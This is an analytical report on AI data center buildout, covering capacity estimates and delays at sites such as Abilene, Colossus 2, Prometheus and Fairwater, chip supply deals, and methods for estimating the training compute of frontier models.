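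To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI also multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. That reduces the 286 megawatts for all four buildings to about 216, of which 170 were in operation by November. The result is about 480 H100e per megawatt, or 40% of what GB200 racks provide.

Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in the United States. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, which would be roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 even if the estimate for that site were exact. Colossus 2 is therefore almost certainly several times larger, but Cottier and Bye's statement that Horinger has "less than one-tenth" of its computing power is a little less certain.

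Horinger's rank within China is much less certain. Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed it. One is a campus run by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100e, which is about 50% more than the estimate for Horinger but still within Horinger's interval.

The $6.4 billion cost estimate for Horinger is less reliable than the estimate of its power. Epoch AI multiplies the IT power of every site by the same $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever chips it contains. Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the Chinese company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of another campus in Inner Mongolia at one-fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. A single worldwide price is therefore probably too crude for China.

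### Which chips, how busy, and for whom

For most sites, Epoch AI infers the type of chip by looking up which chips the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier and assuming that the building contains the same mix. If a site actually has H100s where the estimate assumes GB200s, its compute will be 43% lower than estimated, even if the power figure is exact. The reasoning could also be circular, because the ownership data for xAI and some of the data for Amazon come from studies of their data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to infer chip types.

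Moving fans and water vapor indicate that a building is operating, but not how many of its racks are full or how heavily the chips are being used. Cooling equipment shows how much heat a building could remove, but a company may install it before it has enough chips to need that much cooling. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish when a site starts up. None of these observations distinguishes training from inference.

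Outsiders also miss some sites entirely. Data centers under 100 megawatts attract less attention, and Epoch AI warns that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. The database therefore can't replace sales estimates as a measure of the world's total compute.

Users are often harder to identify than owners because rental contracts are private. Epoch AI describes the VNET campus as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance" and marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. Users can also change while a site looks the same from above. Epoch AI's record series lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even for 2024, although Anthropic agreed to rent it only in 2026.

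## How much of the announced construction gets built, and when

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American data centers already under construction would each pass one gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. All five missed their dates, most by roughly two to four months and Meta's Prometheus by much longer. Projects that have only been announced are far less reliable, and the available counts of how many fail vary widely.

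### Abilene

The Abilene campus, which Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center program. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that two of its eight buildings were running in March 2026 and the other six were due by mid-2026, for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts. The third and fourth buildings were due in March, according to building permits. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they still weren't online in June, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they started running in late May.

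On 10 September Oracle told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, 75% of the total, and gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI counts all eight as operating since 1 November, but no image or statement confirms this. It chose that date because building 8 looked about as far along in March as building 3 had looked seven months before starting up. Epoch AI now thinks building 3 took almost eight months from that stage, so the same reasoning would put building 8's start in mid-November.

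OpenAI and Oracle had also discussed expanding the campus to about two gigawatts, but they dropped the plan in March 2026. Bloomberg attributed the decision to difficult financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts. The Information reported that power for the expansion was still a year away, by which time Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be on sale. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's head of compute, Sachin Katti, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that Nvidia then gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and tried to bring in Meta. Microsoft eventually took the space in the expansion that headlines had called canceled, and Epoch AI expects the first part to open in September 2027.

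### Colossus 2

xAI, now SpaceXAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in Memphis at the end of February 2025 and planned to finish in 12 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 239 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 on 15 June. It therefore passed a gigawatt of facility power within about 15 months of land clearing, later than planned but extremely fast.

Capacity reached the June figure of 1.1 million H100e two weeks earlier than Epoch AI had projected. The evidence for this is indirect. SpaceX's stock market filing described a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s, and satellite images showed enough cooling equipment and gas turbines to run them.

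Much of the speed came from turbines that xAI installed across the state border in Mississippi. In April, civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that the company was running them without permits. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in mid-May, and xAI told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A ruling against xAI could shut down capacity that Epoch AI already counts as built.

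### Prometheus and Hyperion

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would bring a one-gigawatt cluster called Prometheus online in 2026, Economy Middle East reported. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build, and ordered gas power plants to supply the electricity.

In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e and expected a million by 1 October. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, infrared drone footage from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four of the six tents in one group. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no working power plant. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 536,000 H100e and now expects 989,000 in July 2027.

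It also lowered its figure for the spring to 419,000. Its record series had listed Prometheus as the world's largest site in February and again in May 2026, but on the new numbers Amazon's New Carlisle campus was ahead both times. Meta will probably miss its own target too. Epoch AI expects 676 megawatts of IT power by the end of November, or about 810 to 950 megawatts for the whole facility, depending on the cooling overhead.

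Meta has expanded its plans for its next campus, Hyperion in Louisiana, but nothing is running there yet. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project with more than two gigawatts, and in July 2026 raised that to five gigawatts and over $50 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. Meta gave no new timetable (Oladimeji, 2026, *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW*). Two buildings had roofs by April 2026. In *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI expects the first phase, with 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, in January 2028, as it did in 2025. It finds no concrete evidence that this site alone will reach five gigawatts.

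### Fairwater

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would start operating in March 2026 and that the whole campus would be finished by September 2027. The first building started operating on 16 April. In June, Microsoft declared Fairwater "fully operational" and ahead of schedule, according to W.Media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). This seems to describe only the first building, which has 16% of the IT power that Epoch AI expects the finished campus to have (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*). Microsoft has since redesigned most of the rest, and Epoch AI now expects the last nine buildings in May 2028, eight months later than it forecast in 2025.

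At the second Fairwater site, near Atlanta, equipment still lay around one building in mid-May 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* assumes that the last two buildings began operating a month later. Epoch AI had forecast in 2025 that the campus would be near one gigawatt about three months before that. The finished campus has 636 megawatts of IT power, so its total power is probably below one gigawatt even with cooling included.

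### A campus without gas

Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico shows how far a funded project can slip. Its public schedule had operations starting in late 2026, but in June 2026 Oracle told investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029 (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives a faster timeline, projecting 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028.

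The developer had planned two gas power plants, each expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State regulators calculated that one of them could emit 521 tons. In April Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but need the same gas. The pipeline to supply it then became the obstacle. New Mexico had refused it a route across state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review that made its planned August start impossible.

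### The mid-2026 projections as a test

Epoch AI's June 2026 series gave dates for four sites that were due to reach 800,000 H100e or more within five months.

| Site | Projected | Latest estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 820,000 on 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million on 1 July | 1.1 million on 15 June, inferred | 2 weeks early |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million on 1 October | 536,000 on 31 August; 989,000 expected in July 2027 | 9 months |
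| Abilene | 1.0 million on 1 November | 764,000 on 10 September, from Oracle's statement | unknown |

When each site is counted on its own projected date, the four had 3.1 to 3.4 million H100e in place, about 79–86% of the projected 3.9 million. The range depends on whether Abilene's last two buildings had started.

Epoch AI published a forecast date for New Carlisle that was only about ten days away, and the site missed it by four months. Even short-term forecasts can therefore be wrong by months, because uncertainty about a site's current state can matter as much as uncertainty about its future.

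The entries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* come automatically from its dataset, so a "buildout progress" entry that falls on the forecast date may only mean that the date has passed. The listed capacity of Lake Mariner, a site Anthropic uses, rose to 293,000 H100e on 31 October, the day the June series had projected an increase there. Abilene's listed capacity also rose on its projected date, 1 November.

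The November 2025 forecasts of when sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power also look too early. Epoch AI's later estimates, converted to facility power, put New Carlisle about two months late and Colossus 2 two to four months late. Abilene was due in July but had only about 880 megawatts, across six buildings, on 10 September, so it was at least six weeks late. Prometheus should reach one gigawatt between January and July 2027, eight to 14 months after its forecast date.

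### What became of the supply deals

Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI changed the most. In early 2026, the planned investment of up to $100 billion became a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The hardware plans continued in other forms. The largest is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has secured up to about eight gigawatts. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total.

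Nvidia's guarantees for the Ohio site cover the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent (Dina 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera 2026), a personal newsletter based on the companies' regulatory filings. That is consistent with the 2028 date for the first 800 megawatts.

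Under AMD's agreement with OpenAI, the first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. In July AMD said that Helios, the server rack OpenAI will use, was in full production and would start shipping by the end of September (The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026)). The Abilene data center took about 15 months from its first racks to reach 618 megawatts, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have a gigawatt of AMD hardware running by the end of December.

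Meta has a similar agreement with AMD for up to six gigawatts. By 1 November it had installed its first Helios racks, but only for testing, and neither company disclosed how many. The Russian report *AMD установила первые системы Helios в дата-центрах крупнейшего партнёра по ИИ* (2026) cautions that a gigawatt target doesn't mean Meta has ordered any specific amount. AMD also agreed to a two-gigawatt deal with Anthropic in July (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). AMD's deals with the three customers total up to 14 gigawatts, though the product had barely begun to ship.

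Custom chips have a somewhat better record. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, but it isn't clear how much of the planned 10 gigawatts those shipments cover. Epoch AI puts Lake Mariner at 125,600 of Google's TPU v7s and 210 megawatts. If those count toward Anthropic's deal for up to a million TPUs, this site has about an eighth of the maximum number of chips and a fifth of the gigawatt due in 2026. Anthropic may well have more TPUs elsewhere.

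Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI beyond the original Abilene campus. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes a post in which Oracle said it had completed the leases by March 2026. Much work remains between signing a lease and running chips. Another of Oracle's Texas sites for OpenAI, planned for 1,400 megawatts, had no power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

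### Why projects run late

At the best-documented sites, the usual problem is a lack of electricity. Meta's finished tents stood idle because they had no working gas plants, and OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion partly because power was a year away. Companies build their own plants because a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. But they then have to wait for equipment. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main equipment lines for three to four years, and one transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, takes three to five years to get.

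Construction itself causes smaller delays, which mainly affect newcomers. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, whose developer had never built a data center in the United States. The developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers were late and installing the cooling took longer than building the shell. At a campus in Denton, Texas, the developer Core Scientific blamed delays on permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200.

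That redesign is the clearest case here of chips delaying a building. Shortages of chips and memory caused none of the long delays above, but they could still limit how fast companies fill completed sites. Chip generations also affect schedules, since a tenant may refuse to fill a late building with chips that are about to be outdated.

Financing helped end OpenAI's expansion at Abilene, and Oracle reportedly carries more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. But Epoch AI concludes in its case study of Anthropic, summarized on its data center page, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Financing seems more likely to affect which company gets a site than whether anyone builds on it.

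A Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* found that 71% of American adults oppose AI data centers in their area. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that protests often stop projects that exist only on paper but rarely stop funded ones already under way. In New Mexico, opposition delayed the project by months at least when regulators postponed their decision, citing about 7,155 public comments.

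Government pauses work in much the same way. Texas halted approvals of new data centers in August 2026, but Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* expected little effect on the nearly $90 billion of projects already under construction there. Such a pause would mostly reduce what opens in 2028 and later, so its effect can't be judged from the capacity added in 2026.

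### Discounting an announcement

A useful first step is to split a project into phases and give each its own date:

expected capacity by a date = sum over phases of (capacity × chance of completion × chance of running by that date)

This leaves at most 0.8 of the Ohio campus's advertised 8 gigawatts by the end of 2028, because no other phase has a date that early.

The second step is to find out how far each phase has progressed. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as high-risk until it has at least two of land, a defined power source, and approved permits. New Mexico's record suggests requiring all three, plus a fuel supply. The adjustments in the next table come from the cases above.

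| Stage | Adjustment | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | count nothing for the next two years, and perhaps a quarter eventually | one firm's judgment of the Texas queue |
| Land secured, power or permits unsettled | add about two years | one site, New Mexico |
| Under construction, power settled | add up to a third of the remaining time | two sites, Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion |
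| Buildings finished, power plant unfinished | use the power plant's date | one site, Prometheus |
| Power and cooling in place, last halls being fitted out | add two to four months | four sites |
| Owner reports delivery to the user | count it in full | Oracle's statement on Abilene |

The "quarter" is based on requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of large connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of this "phantom" demand, which leaves about 24%. Nobody can check that share until the projects have had time to succeed or fail.

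There is also little evidence for "a third of the remaining time". In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to take about 22 more months, and its new date makes that about 30. Hyperion's date hasn't moved. The estimate of two to four months has better support, but it measures errors in Epoch AI's forecasts, which already allow for some optimism by the companies. Developers' own dates need a larger allowance for delay, particularly when the developer is a newcomer like the one in New Jersey, which took more than twice as long as it had promised.

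The share of announced capacity that gets built by a given date also depends on how far away that date is. Colossus 2 was exceptionally fast, with its first 239 megawatts running within eight months of land clearing. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months, and the one at Fairwater Wisconsin took almost three years. A site that hasn't broken ground will therefore usually add nothing within 12 months, and most new capacity one to two years out should come from sites already under construction. Beyond two years, forecasters have no measured completion rate for multi-gigawatt projects, because the deals of autumn 2025 are barely a year old. Any estimate of the share built by 2030 is a guess, and it could be too low as well as too high, since Hyperion's planned capacity more than doubled.

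### How selection distorts the record

How much announced AI construction appears to be on schedule depends largely on which projects are counted. In April 2026 Bloomberg used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts to open in the United States that year but found only five under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half the capacity faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than five gigawatts, and that Sightline's list is weighted toward speculative projects. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of hyperscalers' self-built North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. The company sells that forecast, and stability doesn't prove accuracy, but its objection to the five-gigawatt figure is specific and plausible.

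Epoch AI's data has the opposite bias, because its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes planned sites only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. Projects cancelled before then are left out, so the completion rate in this data is a poor guide to announcements in general. Early failures are also hard to count, because developers often withdraw a proposal before a public vote and move elsewhere.

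Looking only at sites expected to set records adds a further bias. A site makes that list partly because its forecast is high and its date is early, so errors on the list will tend toward optimism. But these sites also belong to rich companies in a hurry, which may finish sooner than an ordinary developer would.

Figures for well-known sites are also corrected more often. An infrared camera flown over Prometheus revealed Meta's shortfall there, and investors' questions to Oracle brought out Abilene's progress. The projected figure for a less prominent data center can go unchecked for months, so the recorded delays probably understate the delays at such sites.

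## From a developer's chips to the compute of a training run

Estimating the size of a training run from a data center's capacity requires knowing how many chips the developer used and for how long. Developers of closed models rarely publish either figure. Outsiders estimate a run's size from its hardware, from the model itself, or, when they know too little about both, from the model's test scores.

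### Estimating from the hardware

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

The peak rate has to match the number format used in training. With 100,000 H100s training at 16 bits for 100 days, at 40% utilization, the result is:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, large runs typically reach 30–50% utilization. That range would put this example between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a fairly small error compared with the error from wrongly guessing the number of chips or days.

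A site with one million H100e could do ten times as much in 100 days, or 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, if it trained at 16 bits. But H100-equivalents are defined by the 8-bit rate, so an analyst might multiply by 1,979 TFLOP/s instead of 989 and get 6.8 × 10^27. Even an 8-bit run would probably fall short of that, because utilization tends to drop at 8 bits. In SemiAnalysis's H100 tests, switching to 8 bits raised the actual speed by only 46%, which would give this site about 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

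*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) avoided this mistake by using 16-bit rates to match GPT-4's training. With 8-bit rates, the same building would have seemed able to do more than 40 such runs a month. Readers can't tell the format from a published total in FLOP, since Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

### Estimating from the model

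The other main method needs only the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens the model processes in training (D), counting repeated tokens each time:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Epoch AI's worked example is the original transformer, the 2017 language model whose design most later ones follow. It had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 61 million parameters in tables that convert words into numbers, which the formula counts even though looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Without those parameters, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

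Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should include only the active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 20 times as much.

Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available, because it requires no guess about utilization. Using both methods is better still, since an error in the chip count doesn't affect the token count. If each estimate is within a factor of three of the truth and the errors are independent, their geometric mean should be within a factor of about 2.2.

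Disagreement between the methods is also informative. If the parameters and tokens implied 10^27 FLOP for the 100-day H100 run above, the chips would have had to run at 117% of their 16-bit peak. That would mean either that the developer trained at 8 bits or that one of the reported numbers is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right if all the numbers come from the same leak.

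When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. Epoch AI used this method for some of the models on its list of those above 10^25 FLOP. The method overestimates the compute of models with better training methods.

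### Estimates for individual models

| Model and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | leaked chip count and duration |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | roughly 1 to 6 × 10^26 | estimated cluster size and duration |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | consistent with the size of xAI's cluster |
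| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | no estimate found | more than 100,000 GPUs; duration unknown |

According to leaked details SemiAnalysis published in July 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 16 bits and 30–50% utilization, those chips could have performed 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which puts Epoch AI's estimate near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI labels its estimate "speculative", a category in which the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. That margin seems too cautious if the leak is accurate, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed the leak.

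Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, these ranges imply a training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The usual figure of 4.6 × 10^26 is possible but demanding. At 16 bits and 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need 135 days, and xAI's Colossus 1 had reached that size only about five months before the release. The true figure may well be lower, unless xAI trained partly at 8 bits or used chips that it added during the run.

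Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which probably means the largest for which it has an estimate. The 10% difference from Grok 3 is far smaller than the likely error in either figure. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Renting enough H100s for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, would cost about $700 million, so the compute and cost estimates for Grok 4 are roughly compatible.

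Apart from informal guesses, no public estimate of training compute has turned up for any closed model released in 2026. The most detailed disclosure is about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model's training run its largest so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Jensen Huang, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, identified the GPUs as Grace Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

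PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) interprets the post as meaning 100,000 racks. That would be 7.2 million GPUs, about 18 times what the finished Abilene campus should hold. But the same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the training run was the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, so the figure refers to GPUs, not racks.

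A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak of about 2,500 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would do 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but OpenAI has not publicly indicated how long the run would be. A 50-day run at 16 bits would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 200-day run at 8 bits about 2.5 × 10^27. Astra's training compute could therefore be anywhere from slightly less than Grok 4's to five times as much.

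### Growth since 2020

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The trend is fitted to models that were among the five largest at release.

The starting date affects the measured growth rate because language models began far behind the largest AI systems of other kinds, so a trend that starts in 2017 includes several years of catching up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that notable language models' compute grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest at each date, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, roughly when GPT-3 caught up with the rest of the field.

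Growth looks slower when measured from one record run to another. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year. If Astra's run used between 4 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, growth from GPT-3 to Astra averaged 3.2- to 4.2-fold a year. This comparison doesn't refute the fitted trend, because it depends on only two models and GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time. The rate would also be higher if there has been a larger run that outsiders haven't estimated. Still, the estimates for individual models fit fourfold growth at least as well as fivefold.

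More chips, faster chips and longer runs have driven the increase. Epoch AI measured each factor from 2018 onward among the ten largest models at each date.

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

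The three components multiply to only 3.65. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since it doesn't know all three values for every model. Better utilization may also explain some of the gap. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models with available figures, which would bring the product to about 4.0, but Epoch AI considered the sample too small to include.

These factors also can't be applied directly to the fivefold trend, which starts two years later. For runs since 2020, Epoch AI found that length grew 1.4-fold a year. If total compute grew fivefold a year, more chips, faster chips and better utilization together must have contributed about 3.6-fold. These three account for most of the growth, and their share will rise if runs stop getting longer.

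### What else the chips are doing

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A single 16-bit training run using all of them for 100 days at 40% utilization would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had added more chips by the time Astra came out.

The most detailed evidence on what developers do with the rest is Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Together with training, this brought compute spending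 on research and development to $5 billion.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final training run, the one that produced the released version of a model. Its estimates total about $500 million, roughly 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending and 7% of all its compute spending. OpenAI spent the rest of the R&D money on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. It would have cost about $390 million at the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and rental price, and $1.2 billion at the top of all three. The exact share of R&D compute that went to final runs is therefore uncertain, but it was almost certainly a minority, since even the higher figure would make it only about a quarter. The spending figures are also uncertain, because the documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the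 last quarter.

Two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 had to disclose their R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of the developers' final training runs by converting FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplying by rental prices.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
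|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. For MiniMax's one 8-bit model, Denain and Wu also used the peak rate of the H100's slower plug-in card, which raises their estimate of its training cost by about 31%.

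Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive on whether companies that trail the leaders spend a larger share on final runs. Such companies might do so because they can copy methods that others have already tested, and MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending. Final runs probably had a higher share of the actual FLOP, because experiments usually use chips less efficiently.

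### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's training compute had grown about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Another 100-fold increase would have taken GPT-5 to around 10^27 FLOP or more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

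A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then post-trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training much more valuable.

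Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million and help at least as much. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match the original model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for a total of $22 million.

OpenAI could still have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training requires many experiments and carefully prepared tasks, and both take longer with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

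This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the spending data. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a lack of money for compute probably doesn't explain the smaller run. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one.

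GPT-5 also shows why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to training compute. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so an analyst who relied on those scores would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 took more compute to train. The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

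### What counts as one run

Whether an estimate included post-training hardly mattered when it took about 1% of the compute. Reinforcement learning, the main method behind reasoning models, has made including it more important. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model's training.

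The 6ND formula doesn't cover all this work. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates four attempts of equal length and trains on only one, each token trained on takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter. Applying the formula to those tokens alone would miss more than half the compute.

The hardware formula has the opposite problem, because chips run at much lower utilization when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on the chips they studied. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, so the right range is unclear. If the 100-day run on 100,000 H100s spent half its time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the total would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10^26.

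Epoch AI includes a base model's pretraining in the training compute of any model built on it. It counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one run, so the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. Some regulations may instead count each released version separately, which could matter under the EU's AI Act, where models above 10^25 FLOP face additional scrutiny. Applying Epoch AI's convention also requires knowing how a model was made. For example, by mid-November 2026, Epoch AI had tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. This model and GPT-6 Astra count as one run if OpenAI made the newer model by training the older one further, but as two if OpenAI started from a new base model.

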